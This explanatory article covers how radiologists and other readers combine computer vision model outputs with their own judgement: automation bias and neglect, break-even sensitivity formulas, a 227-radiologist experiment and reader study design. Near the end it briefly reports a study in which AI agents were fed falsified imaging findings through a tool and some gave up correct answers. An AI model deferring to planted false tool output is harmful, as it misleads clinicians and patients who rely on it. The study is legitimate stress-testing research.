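# Computer vision decision support and its users: how to test and design the human-algorithm system as a whole

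## What a human-algorithm system is and why the model's own accuracy does not describe it

A human-algorithm system consists of a model, the display that shows its output, the people who see that output and the rules they work under. The system's accuracy is the accuracy of the final decisions. In medicine the model is often a computer vision model, a program that has learned from many labelled images to recognise patterns in new ones, and the person who decides is a radiologist, a pathologist or another doctor who interprets images. Police forces use computer vision models to compare faces, and factories use them to look for defects.

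In breast screening, a woman with no symptoms has a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. A model scores the image and draws a box around any region that resembles a tumour. A radiologist, whom researchers call the reader, looks at the image with the boxes on it and decides whether to recall the woman for more tests or send her a normal result. A prompt is any box, score or other mark that the model places on the image. Reading is aided if the reader sees the model's output and unaided if not.

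| What the model does | A good response | A bad response |
|---|---|---|
| Correct mark: it boxes a tumour | Recall the woman | Dismiss the box as a false alarm |
| Missed cancer: it leaves a tumour unmarked | Find the tumour anyway and recall her | Take the silence as reassurance and send a normal result |
| False mark: it boxes healthy tissue | Look, and dismiss the box | Recall a healthy woman |
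| Correct silence: it leaves a healthy image unmarked | Send a normal result | Recall her for something harmless |

One image can combine several of these results. For example, the model may box a harmless lump and leave the tumour next to it unmarked. If the radiologist recalls the woman because of the lump, the result is a success in a tally by woman but a miss in a tally by lesion.

Testing the model on stored images, with no reader present, provides only the results in the left-hand column, but what happens to the woman depends on the other two columns.

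### The measures, on 1,000 women

Onega, Kerlikowske and Lee (2023), in *National Performance Benchmarks for Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, give figures from everyday American practice. They collected 458,175 screening examinations by tomosynthesis, a kind of mammography that images the breast in layers, and 3,018 of these belonged to women with cancer. Scaled down to 1,000 women and rounded to whole people, the radiologists' decisions look like this:

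| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 6 | 77 | 83 |
| Not recalled | 1 | 916 | 917 |
| Total | 7 | 993 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of cases in which the condition is present, here about 0.7%. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the reader calls positive, 6 of 7 in the table, or 87.4% before the counts were rounded. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that the reader calls negative, 916 of 993, or 92.2%. A reader who recalled nobody would be right about 993 women in 1,000 but would find no cancer, so the percentage of correct answers alone is useless in screening.

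One percentage point of specificity also represents far more women than one percentage point of sensitivity, about 150 in every 15,000 compared with about one. Even with a specificity above 90%, only about one in 14 recalled women has cancer.

To fill in such a table, researchers need a reference standard, which is the best available determination of who had cancer. Onega and colleagues counted a woman as having cancer if she was diagnosed within 12 months of the mammogram and before her next screening. Longer follow-up finds more cancers, and most of those found late are counted as misses. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, which evaluated Google's mammography model in Britain's National Health Service, used 39 months of follow-up and reported a sensitivity of 43.7% for the first human reader. The women, the service and the reference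 standard all differed from those in the American study, and longer follow-up by itself lowers sensitivity, so this figure does not show that British readers are half as good as American ones.

Most findings on a chest X-ray have no definitive test, so Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, pooled the opinions of five experienced chest radiologists and scored everyone against their pooled judgment. They note that accuracy in their experiment therefore means agreement with that panel. Any claim that a model "beats" readers is likewise relative to a reference standard.

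The threshold is the score above which the model shows a prompt or calls a case positive. A mammography model typically produces a score, and someone chooses the threshold. Lowering it reduces missed cancers but increases false marks. The product in *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* gives each suspicious lesion a score up to 100, and its developer recommends recall at 10 or more. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* derived a cut-off of 23 for a whole case by maximising the sum of sensitivity and specificity. At that setting, the model had a sensitivity of 83.8% and a specificity of 81.8%, and it flagged 18.6% of cases. The share flagged ranged from 5.0% on one manufacturer's machines to 23.5% on another's.

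At this cut-off, the model flags 186 of every 1,000 women, about five of whom have cancer. A radiologist who recalled them all would recall more than twice as many women as the Americans in the table did, and nobody would run a screening service that way. The cut-off makes sense only if a person dismisses most of the flags and keeps the right ones, and the model's sensitivity and specificity don't measure whether the person can do that. The rule for choosing the cut-off also treats a point of sensitivity and a point of specificity as equal, even though women without cancer outnumber women with it by about 150 to 1 and a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary recall.

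Readers can also misunderstand the model's score. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane warns his trainees that an output of 87 does not mean an 87% chance of cancer. A model may rank images well, placing most cancers near the top, even if its scores don't match how often cancer is actually present.

### Decision support and full automation

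Decision support is software that informs a decision a person makes, whereas under full automation the software's output is the decision. If a clinic let a model send out normal results for women whose images no radiologist had seen, the model's own accuracy, measured on that clinic's patients at that clinic's threshold, would describe the system quite well for those women. Once a person can overrule the model, its accuracy no longer describes the system well. Agarwal and colleagues note that the clinical tools approved by the American regulator mostly support a person's decision, so for most products in use the model's figures describe only part of the system's performance.

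Many arrangements fall between the two. In MASAI, a Swedish screening trial with about 106,000 women, the model's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram, and the model marked suspicious findings for them (Lund University, *AI support in breast cancer screening*). The software thus automated the division of labour and supported the recall decision. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a sensitivity of 80.5% in the AI group, which describes the performance of the whole arrangement, including the radiologists.

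In *Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination*, Wilson, Natali and colleagues (2025) propose eight dimensions on which such arrangements differ, including who controls the decision, how much the tasks of person and machine overlap, and when each contributes. They avoid calling the software a teammate or partner because those words suggest intent and accountability, which they would reserve for humans. The word "system" also avoids suggesting that the software has these qualities.

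### Omission, commission and neglect

The terms for what goes wrong between people and automated aids come from aviation and process control, and are older than today's models. In the 1990s, as cockpit computers took over calculating routes and detecting faults, psychologists began to ask what pilots did when the computer was wrong. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of computerised aircraft in simulated flights. They used the term automation bias for errors that arise when people treat automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that they rely on the cues instead of looking for themselves. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* traces how the idea later moved into research on clinical decision support.

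In *Automation*, a report to NASA from the same research programme, Skitka divides the errors into two kinds. In an omission error, a person fails to notice a problem because the aid failed to detect it. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's instruction without checking it against other information, or despite other information that contradicts it. For the radiologist, an omission error is a tumour she misses because no box surrounds it. A commission error would be recalling a patient because of a box around tissue that has looked the same on every mammogram for ten years.

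People miss things even without an aid, so measuring how many omission errors an aid causes requires a comparison group that works without one. Skitka gave the same task to two groups of students, 80 in all. They tracked a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and one group had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. On six of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce the event, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of the six, against 0.18 in the unaided group. On six others, the aid's instruction contradicted the gauges, and students followed it on an average of 3.92, although they knew that the gauges were always right and the aid was not. These were undergraduates doing a simplified task, so the rates will not carry over to radiologists, but the study design does.

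In that experiment, students with the aid responded correctly to more events overall than students without it (88.67 out of 100, compared with 83.68), so an aid can improve the average while creating new errors. The students with the aid also underestimated it, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. A user of a medical product may therefore rely on it too heavily even while saying that it is often wrong.

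People can also rely on automation too little. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley called this disuse, and used misuse for relying on automation too much. They added a third term, abuse, for when designers and managers automate a task without due regard for how this affects the performance of the people who remain. They attributed disuse largely to false alarms, which are often numerous because whoever sets the alarm ignores how rare the real event is. The 186 flags for five detected cancers are an example of these conditions. A radiologist who has dismissed 30 boxes in a row may well dismiss the next one, even if it marks a tumour.

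Agarwal and colleagues make this pair of opposites measurable. They define automation bias as giving the model's output too much weight relative to the reader's own information, and automation neglect as giving it too little. Their definition of automation bias is broader than the aviation one. It covers both a radiologist who stops searching once the model has found nothing and one who searches properly, sees the tumour and then dismisses it because of the model's output. Skitka had already studied which of these happens, using written scenarios about an aeroplane, a car and a nuclear power plant. The same reader could also show both bias and neglect, for example by trusting the model too much when it marks nothing and too little when it draws a box.

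Anchoring is a related but separate effect in which a person's judgement moves towards a value or answer they saw beforehand. A colleague's opinion or a number in the referral letter can cause it, as can a model's score. A radiologist who would have put the chance of cancer at 10% may say 30% after seeing a high score. She should move some way towards useful evidence, but moving further than the evidence warrants is automation bias. Because anchoring depends on what the person sees first, a clinic can try to reduce it by changing the order of work. Pesapane tells trainees to form their own reading before they open the model's output.

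### The claim to test

Two systems that contain the same model can therefore differ in accuracy because of the display, the order of work or the people. An experimenter can test this claim by changing one of those three factors while keeping the software version, the threshold, the kind of patients and the reference standard fixed, then comparing the sensitivity and specificity of the final decisions. The experimenter needs both measures because a reader who simply recalls more women will find more cancers without getting better at telling the sick from the healthy. If realistic changes in display, order and staff made no difference beyond chance, the claim would be false for that model, and a clinic could evaluate one arrangement and assume that the others would perform equally well.

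The same model can lead to different detection rates depending on how radiologists use it. As a hypothetical example, suppose two clinics use a model with a sensitivity of 84%, so it marks 84 of every 100 cancers. In the first clinic, radiologists read each image before seeing the model's marks. They wrongly dismiss 4 of the correct marks but find 10 of the 16 unmarked cancers, so they detect 90 in total. In the second clinic, the marks are visible from the start, and the radiologists search the rest of the image less thoroughly. They also dismiss 4 correct marks but find only 3 of the unmarked cancers, so they detect 83, one fewer than the model marked.

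The display, the order of work and the people using the model can each plausibly make a difference. Pesapane warns that a saliency map, a coloured overlay of the regions that influenced the model, shows which regions mattered but not why, and can make a wrong output more convincing. The order of work determines whether the reader has formed her own view before she sees the model's answer. Radiologists also differ a good deal before any new model is introduced. In the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium's *Performance Measures*, updated in 2026, 94.3% of American radiologists were within the range that experts consider acceptable for sensitivity in tomosynthesis screening, but only 72.1% were within the range for specificity. The same boxes on an image will affect a reader who already recalls too many women differently from one who recalls few.

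Radiologists now argue for evaluating the model together with its user. Pesapane writes that "the unit of evaluation must be the clinician-model pair" and points to computer-aided detection, an earlier generation of marking software that American clinics adopted widely before large studies failed to show the expected benefit. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review, notes that most studies still evaluate algorithms in isolation and calls for prospective studies of how radiologists and software perform together. Wilson and colleagues, writing from computer science, similarly argue that an evaluation can predict what will happen in a clinic only if people have to respond to the tool during the evaluation.

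Pesapane's evidence about the human-algorithm pair is weaker than his conclusion. He compares two studies published a week apart in the summer of 2026. In one, readers missed more cancers when the software wrongly gave the all-clear. In the other, software brought general radiologists closer to the detection rate of specialists. He attributes the contrast to the human using the algorithm. But the decline in the first study occurred on cases where the software was wrong, while the gain in the second was overall, so the same radiologist could show both effects. To attribute a difference to the reader, the display or the order of work, researchers have to keep the model and the mix of cases the same.

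## Calculating what a model and a reader can achieve together

How many cancers a radiologist will find with a model's help depends on the share of cancers the model marks, the share of marked cancers she recalls, and the share of unmarked cancers she finds. A clinic with rough estimates of all three can work out whether the model is likely to raise or lower her sensitivity.

### Sensitivity and the break-even point

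Let a be the model's sensitivity. Let h1 be the reader's sensitivity on cancers that the model marks, and h0 her sensitivity on cancers that it misses. Since the model either marks a cancer or misses it, the pair's sensitivity is the average of h1 and h0, weighted by how often each situation occurs:

sensitivity of the pair = a·h1 + (1 − a)·h0

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, applied this formula, written in terms of failures, to an earlier generation of mammography software. The formula also holds for a reader who never sees the marks, because researchers can sort the cancers afterwards into those the model would have marked and those it would have missed. On a given set of cancers, showing her the marks can change her sensitivity only by changing h1 or h0.

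Suppose a radiologist working alone finds 85% of the cancers the model would mark and 71% of those it would miss. When she sees the model's marks, she finds 93% of the marked cancers but only 39% of the unmarked ones. The 71% and 39% figures come from an eye-tracking study, and the other two are assumptions.

| Share of cancers the model marks | Reader alone | Reader with the model | Model alone |
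|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 82.9% | 84.9% | 85% |
| 70% | 80.8% | 76.8% | 70% |

In the top row, out of 100 cancers, the marks help her find about seven that she would have missed (8% of 85), and the absence of a mark makes her miss about five that she would have found (32% of 15). In the bottom row, the gain shrinks to between five and six cancers and the loss grows to between nine and ten. Gain and loss are equal when 0.08·a = 0.32·(1 − a), which gives a = 0.80. If a model marks fewer than 80% of cancers, this radiologist would find more of them without it.

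The break-even point depends heavily on how the reader responds to the model. If the absence of a mark lowered her detection of unmarked cancers from 71% to 61% instead of 39%, the model would break even at a sensitivity of 56%. If the marks raised her detection of marked cancers to 89% instead of 93%, it would need a sensitivity of 89%. Buyers therefore can't tell from a vendor's sensitivity figure alone whether the product will help.

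The reader alone also does worse in the bottom row, although her skills are the same, because the example keeps h1 and h0 fixed. The bottom row therefore contains more of the cancers that are hard for both her and the model. This could happen when a second clinic, with different patients, installs the same software. Someone comparing two models on the same cancers would have to estimate h1 and h0 separately for each model, because any cancer that only one of the models marks changes groups.

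### Specificity

For healthy cases, let c be the model's specificity, the share of healthy cases it leaves unmarked. Let k1 be the reader's specificity on those cases, and k0 her specificity on healthy cases that the model falsely marks:

specificity of the pair = c·k1 + (1 − c)·k0

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a reader working alone correctly dismisses 94% of the healthy cases the model would leave unmarked and 84% of those it would mark. Seeing no mark raises the first figure to 97%, and seeing a false mark lowers the second to 75%. If the model's specificity is 82%, the reader's specificity rises from 92.2% to 93.0%, which would mean about eight fewer recalls per 1,000 healthy women. If the model's specificity is 70%, the reader's falls from 91.0% to 90.4%.

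A clinic has to do both calculations together because the same threshold sets a and c. Lowering the threshold can raise the model's sensitivity above break-even but push its specificity below break-even. The extra false marks may also lower h1, because readers get used to dismissing marks.

### Errors that fall on the same hard cases

A radiologist who searched each image as carefully as she would alone, and also recalled every woman whose cancer the model marked, would miss only the cancers that both she and the model miss. In the first row of the table, the model misses 15% of cancers and the radiologist alone misses 17.1%. If these misses were unrelated, both would miss 2.6% of cancers (0.15 × 0.171), and the pair could reach a sensitivity of 97.4%. But she misses 29% of the cancers that the model misses, so both miss 4.35%, and the pair's maximum sensitivity is just under 96%. If she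 missed every cancer that the model misses, the maximum would be 85%, the same as for the model alone. Getting near any of these maximums would probably lower specificity, because a reader who never dismisses a true mark is likely to accept many false ones.

Strigini and colleagues express the overlap as a covariance, which measures how much the cases that are hard for the software are also hard for the reader. A positive covariance reduces what the pair can achieve, while a negative one means that each tends to catch what the other misses. A somewhat less accurate model whose weaknesses differ from the reader's may therefore be more useful than a more accurate one with the same weaknesses as the reader.

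They illustrate this with a made-up population in which 90% of cancers are easy to detect and 10% are difficult. The reader and software together miss 18.9% of all cancers. Cutting the software's misses on easy cancers by a factor of ten lowers this only to 18.7%, because the reader finds most easy cancers whether or not the software marks them. The same improvement on difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1%. They also point out that if the reader's habits stay the same, no improvement to the software can raise the pair's sensitivity above h1.

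A large gap between h1 and h0 does not by itself prove that the model is influencing the reader. In the example above, the gap is 54 percentage points when she sees the marks. It is 14 points even when she works alone, because some cancers are hard for both her and the model, so only the other 40 points are due to the marks. Researchers who record only aided readings can't tell how much of the gap comes from each cause.

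The overlap between people's errors and a model's has to be measured for each task. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that people and AI models made systematically different errors in diagnosing written case descriptions, so each could compensate for the other. *HumanVQA* (2026) compared models with online participants on questions about images. Judged against the participants' consensus, Gemini 3.8 Flash missed 28 questions that people got right, while each model tested correctly answered between 32 and 71 questions that people missed. Neither study used medical images, in which the reader and the model may well both miss a faint tumour in dense tissue for the same reason.

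### How an ideal reader would use the output

A Bayesian reader, who follows the rules of probability exactly, starts with the odds of disease based on her own evidence and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio of the model's output. This ratio is how many times more often that output occurs with the disease than without it. If a mammography model flags 83.8% of women with cancer and 18.2% of women without it, the likelihood ratio of a flag is 0.838 / 0.182, or 4.6. A radiologist who puts the chance of cancer at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, should raise her estimate to about 34% after a flag. If there is no flag, the ratio is 0.162 / 0.818, or about 0.2, and she should lower it to about 2%.

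This calculation assumes that, among women with cancer and among women without it, the flag is independent of what the reader has already seen. But the model and the reader use the same image. If a dense patch has already made her suspicious, and the model usually flags such patches, its flag adds little. Suppose that among images that look like this one to her, the model flags 95% of those with cancer and 60% of those without. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.6, and she should raise her estimate of the probability of cancer from 10% to only 15%. If she treated the flag as independent, she would raise it to 34%, an increase nearly five times as large as it should be.

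On average, a Bayesian reader with correct beliefs about the model does at least as well with its output as without it, because she weights the output by how much it adds to what she already knows. If real readers do worse with a model than without it, they must be combining the information incorrectly.

### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Agarwal and colleagues tested how radiologists combine a model's predictions with other information about a patient. They recruited 227 professional radiologists, more than earlier experiments of this kind, to read chest X-rays of 324 past patients of Stanford's health system. The model, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and gave a probability for each finding. The radiologists read some X-rays on their own, some with the model's probabilities, some with the clinical history, and some with both. The history contained the referring doctor's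 notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the model used. This two-by-two design separates the effect of the predictions from that of the history.

For each finding, the radiologists set a slider to the probability that it was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. In the largest of three versions of the experiment, 159 radiologists saw each patient only once. In another, 33 radiologists read the same 60 cases under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same case. The remaining 35 read 50 cases first without the model and then with it. Repeated readings let the researchers compare a radiologist's belief about the same patient with and without the model's prediction.

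The model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its area under the curve, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, was 0.85. A statistical formula that combined the radiologists' unaided estimates with the model's reached 0.88, so each set of estimates contained some information the other lacked.

The radiologists did not achieve this gain. Seeing the predictions reduced the average distance between their estimates and the model's by 18.3%, but their accuracy did not improve significantly on average, and they took about 4% longer per case. The clinical history, however, reduced their average error by 4.0%.

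The average effect was zero because the predictions helped in some cases and did harm in others. They helped when the model was confident that a finding was absent, and did harm when it gave an intermediate probability. They also helped radiologists who would otherwise have been unsure, and harmed those who would have confidently and correctly ruled a finding out. About 48% of the radiologists improved with the model. A bonus for accuracy made no significant difference, so lack of effort is an unlikely explanation.

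### Why only one of the two mistakes does harm

To explain the pattern, the researchers estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source of information:

log odds of final belief = b · log likelihood ratio of the model's output + d · log odds of the reader's own belief

The logarithms turn the Bayesian multiplication into an addition, so b and d act as weights on the model's evidence and the reader's own. A Bayesian reader has b = d = 1 and works out the likelihood ratio given what she has already seen. Automation bias means that b is greater than d, and automation neglect means that b is less than d. The best-fitting version had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so the radiologists gave the model's evidence much less weight than their own. In that version, they also treated the model's output as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues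 call this signal dependence neglect.

Automation neglect by itself wastes information but does not mislead the reader. Suppose a radiologist recommends follow-up whenever she puts the chance of disease above one in three, and her own estimate is 20%. The model's output, correctly interpreted, has a likelihood ratio of 4, which should take her to 50%. With b = 0.26 and d = 1, she reaches only 26% and doesn't recommend follow-up. This is a mistake, but she would also have made it without the model. Because she always moves in the right direction and never too far, a Bayesian reader would also change any decision that she changes. Agarwal and colleagues prove this for every b below 1 when d = 1.

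Ignoring the overlap, by contrast, can move her estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose that her own estimate is 30% and the model gives a middling probability. On its own, this output would have a likelihood ratio of 2.5, because it is well above the average for all patients. But among X-rays that look as suspicious to her as this one, the model usually gives a higher probability, so the output is mild evidence against disease, with a ratio of 0.8. Her estimate should fall to about 26%. If she uses 2.5 instead, then even with b = 0.26 her estimate rises to 35% and she wrongly recommends follow-up, which she would not have done without the model.

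The experiment shows the same pattern. When the model gave a probability between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their estimates on average, whereas a Bayesian reader would have lowered them. The researchers also sorted the radiologists' assessments by how the model's output, taken on its own, compared with its correct meaning given the radiologist's own view:

| The output taken on its own | Share of assessments | Change in average error when the radiologist saw it |
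|---|---|---|
| Pointed the right way and did not overstate the evidence | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Pointed the right way but overstated the evidence | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Pointed the wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 |

Error here is the distance between the radiologist's stated probability and the reference standard, which is 0 or 1. The three changes nearly cancel out when weighted by their shares (+0.002), which is consistent with the finding of no average gain.

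The explanation has weak points. The proof that neglect is harmless requires d to be exactly 1, but the estimate was 0.88. A value below 1 pulls the reader's own belief towards even odds, which can by itself cause some wrong decisions. Automation bias can also do harm, because a reader who overreacts to the model may cross the threshold for follow-up when a Bayesian reader would not. These radiologists underreacted on average, but individuals varied. The researchers did not preregister this part of the analysis, although the version with both mistakes fitted the data much better than the alternatives they tried.

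The distinction matters for system design. Telling readers to trust the model more, the obvious remedy for automation neglect, would raise b, but if readers still ignored the overlap, it would also enlarge every adjustment they make in the wrong direction.

### Letting the model or the reader decide alone

Agarwal and colleagues then used the radiologists' observed behavior to calculate who should decide each case. Depending on the model's output, a case could go to the model alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the prediction. They set the cost of a reading at $10 and tried a wide range of costs for a missed finding. For cloudy areas in the lungs, the cheapest policy gave almost every case to the model if a missed finding cost less than $100. When that cost was very high, radiologists took part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the prediction. The policy with the fewest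 harmful errors also saved $4.90 of radiologists' time per case compared with having radiologists read everything.

Few cases went to a radiologist with the model's help because one of the two usually did better alone. The model was more accurate than a radiologist who saw its prediction when it predicted with confidence that a finding was absent, and its uncertain predictions made radiologists less accurate. Bayesian readers would have received many more cases to read with the model. The result therefore supports role separation, in which the model and the reader handle different cases, only if readers combine information as badly as these did, and better training might change the result. The calculation also treats each finding separately, though a real X-ray may show several, and assumes that radiologists would read the same way if they knew the model had already removed the clear cases.

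The model's lead over the radiologists also depends on the reference standard. A finding counted as present if the five chest specialists gave it an average probability above 50%, but in more than a quarter of cases their average was not clearly above or below 50%. When the researchers instead scored each participant and the model against the pooled readings of the other participants, the model was more accurate than only 43% to 48% of the radiologists. This alternative may favour the participants, who probably share habits that the five specialists don't have. The model's predictions brought no average gain under any standard the researchers tried, so that result is more reliable than the model's lead.

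### Results across many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and mid-2023, on tasks ranging from classifying images to spotting fake hotel reviews. It measured differences in Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). Similarly, in the first row of the break-even table, the aided reader finds more cancers than the reader alone but slightly fewer than the model alone.

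The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), and when the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one experiment that used the same design for several tasks, people classifying pictures of birds scored 81% alone, the model scored 73%, and people with the model scored 90%. In spotting fake reviews, people scored 55%, the model 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the model. If so, combinations will become harder to justify on accuracy alone as models overtake their users. These averages reflect the models and user habits of the early 2020s, and the experiments differed so much that g = −0.23 is not a reliable forecast for any one clinic.

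The experiments also gave people little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the 74 papers behind the analysis and found that participants were told the right answer after each case in only ten. Typically, participants did about 30 cases in a single session with no practice. Human-AI combinations did slightly better than the stronger of the two alone when participants got feedback (g = 0.12) and slightly worse when they didn't (g = −0.17), though neither figure was clearly different from zero. Without feedback, explanations of the AI's output were associated with worse results. No experiment varied the feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain these results. If feedback does matter, breast screening is a poor place to learn, because a missed cancer may not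 come to light for a year or more, and the radiologist may never hear of it.

A larger synthesis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), has since found the same pattern for generative AI. It used AI agents to find papers and extract 1,955 results from 420 of them. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 results allowed the second comparison. Because the analysis excluded simpler predictive models, it provides little evidence about the specialised classifiers that mark mammograms.

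Studies of cancer imaging give more favourable results, but the comparison is easier. Zhao, Packer and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, reviewed 34 reader studies and pooled 23 of them. With AI, readers' sensitivity rose from 67% to 79% and their specificity from 82% to 87%. Both measures improved, so the readers did not simply call more cases positive. But the review compared aided readers only with unaided ones, so it can't show whether aided readers also beat the model. There were concerns about bias in half of the 34 studies, and half had no more than five or six readers. Cancer was also far more common than in screening. In one study, three-quarters of the X-rays showed lung cancer. A reader who expects cancer in most images will probably search an image the AI hasn't marked more carefully than a reader who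 expects it in one of 150.

*Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, circulated by the health-information network HIFA, analysed 52 studies in clinical settings. It found that AI helped clinicians, juniors more than seniors, but that clinicians and AI together rarely achieved the full benefit of having two different sources of judgement.

### What changes as models improve

Suppose that the model in the break-even example improves until it marks 99% of cancers, while the radiologist still recalls 93% of marked cancers and 39% of unmarked ones. The pair's sensitivity is then 92.5%. Of the 7.5% of cancers they miss, about 6.9 percentage points are cancers that the model marked and she dismissed, and only 0.6 points are cancers that it left unmarked. As a weak model becomes a very good one, the main danger shifts from her being reassured by a missing mark to her dismissing a correct one. She could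 avoid nearly all of these misses by accepting every mark, but she would then recall every healthy woman whom the model falsely marks.

The reader's habits are unlikely to stay the same, however. Strigini and colleagues warned in 2003 that readers might become less attentive as the software improved. They added that readers might not notice the improvement, because cancers are rare and missed ones rarer still. A radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year, with seven cancers per 1,000 women, sees about 35 cancers. A model with a sensitivity of 85% would miss about five of them, and one with a sensitivity of 99% would miss one about every three years. With the more sensitive model, she would get hardly any practice at finding the cancers it misses and would have no reliable way to check whether she still could.

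General-purpose models, which can answer questions about any image, have improved quickly but still make visual mistakes that people easily avoid. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, more than half of them with images. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and a model passed a group only if it answered every variant correctly on all four attempts. On tasks such as counting objects and reading text in a picture, GPT-6.2 Astra passed 90.2% of groups, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 62.4%, and the weakest model passed 4.1%. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of all wrong answers. Giving a model more time to reason did little to reduce these errors. Gemini 4 Carbon's higher reasoning setting added 42 percentage points on mathematical and symbolic tasks but only 3 on vision.

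These figures are not error rates for everyday use, let alone for mammography, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had answered wrongly, and dropped those that people found hard. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found gaps that many models share. Before GPT-6 Astra was added, 16% of the 2,876 visual items had not been solved by any of the eight models tested in any of three runs.

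People and models find different things hard, so pairing them could help. Kelly and colleagues found that people did best on visual questions and worst on logic and arithmetic, while models showed the reverse. Different models, however, often failed on the same question. In one group of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models got the same variant wrong, although they made few errors on the other three. A clinic that checks one model with another may therefore gain much less than the two models' accuracy suggests, and a person who still looks at the image could be a better check.

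Better models also make h0, the reader's sensitivity on unmarked cancers, much harder to measure. With seven cancers per 1,000 women, a study would need about 95,000 women to include 100 unmarked cancers if the model's sensitivity were 85%, and about 1.4 million if it were 99%.

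## Testing readers with wrong outputs

To predict how a model will affect a clinic, researchers need to know what readers do when it is wrong. Ordinary practice gives them few chances to find out, because screening produces few cancers that the model fails to mark. Researchers therefore run a reader study, in which several readers interpret a fixed set of cases under different conditions. The researchers include planted errors, which are either wrong outputs they show on purpose or cases they choose because the model gets them wrong.

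### Setting up the study

The researchers need each reader's unaided answer to every case, because they can't separate the effect of the marks from the difficulty of the case if they have only aided answers.

In a crossover study, each reader interprets every case twice, weeks apart, once with the model's output and once without. In a sequential study, the reader answers, sees the output and may then change the answer. Researchers can also give the same cases to two groups of readers, one with the model and one without, but then a difference in skill between the groups can look like an effect of the model.

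Most recent experiments are sequential, meaning that readers give an answer before they see the model's and can then revise their own. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance and found this design in 20 of them. The design lets researchers observe whether a reader changes her mind. It can't show whether visible marks make a radiologist search less carefully, because she finishes her search before any marks appear. She may also be reluctant to give up an answer she has already stated. The results therefore apply best to clinics where readers also answer first.

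A crossover study needs a washout interval between the two readings, usually about four weeks, so that readers forget the cases. Without it, a radiologist who found a tumour with the model's help might remember it when reading the same scan unaided the next day. Researchers can check whether memory affected the results by repeating the analysis with only the first session's data. Long intervals also lead to the loss of participants. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) lost 17 of its 68 participants, high-school students who judged knee X-rays for signs of arthritis, before the second session 28 days later.

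Practice, boredom and tiredness change performance between sessions, so a random half of the readers should start with the model and the other half without it. In Baltay and colleagues' study, students' odds of a correct answer were about 24% lower in the second session by one of the two reference standards. If every student had used the model second, the researchers would have blamed the model for that decline.

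If the outputs are simulated, researchers can also randomise which cases get a wrong one. Half the readers can then see a mammogram with a correct suggestion while the rest see the same mammogram with a wrong one, so its difficulty doesn't bias the comparison. Researchers can't choose which cases a real model gets wrong, so the only fair comparison is with unaided readings of the cases it got wrong.

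The set of cases must contain enough model errors. If a model is wrong on 2% of cases, a random sample of 100 contains about two, so researchers have to seek out more. They should count distinct cases as well as readings, because 20 readers misled by one odd image reveal little about other images. They also need both missed findings and false marks, since a reader may be misled by one and not the other. But readers who notice many errors may trust the model less than they would at work, so researchers don't tell them how many to expect.

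The reference standard should be independent of the model and of the readers under test. If the same labels are used to train the model and score the readers, a reader who repeats a mistake the model learned from them is marked correct.

Finally, the researchers should choose their main measure before they see any results, including its denominator and how they will treat uncertain cases. They also need a rule for readers who never looked at the output. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) faced this problem in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, which tested AI agents rather than people. The agents received a false finding only if they chose to use an analysis tool. One agent gave up a correct answer in 3 of 15 cases (20%), but it had used the tool in only 8 of the 15, so the rate was 37.5% among cases where it saw the false finding. A study of radiologists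 would face the same choice if the product showed its marks only when the reader clicked a button.

### Mammography software in 2004

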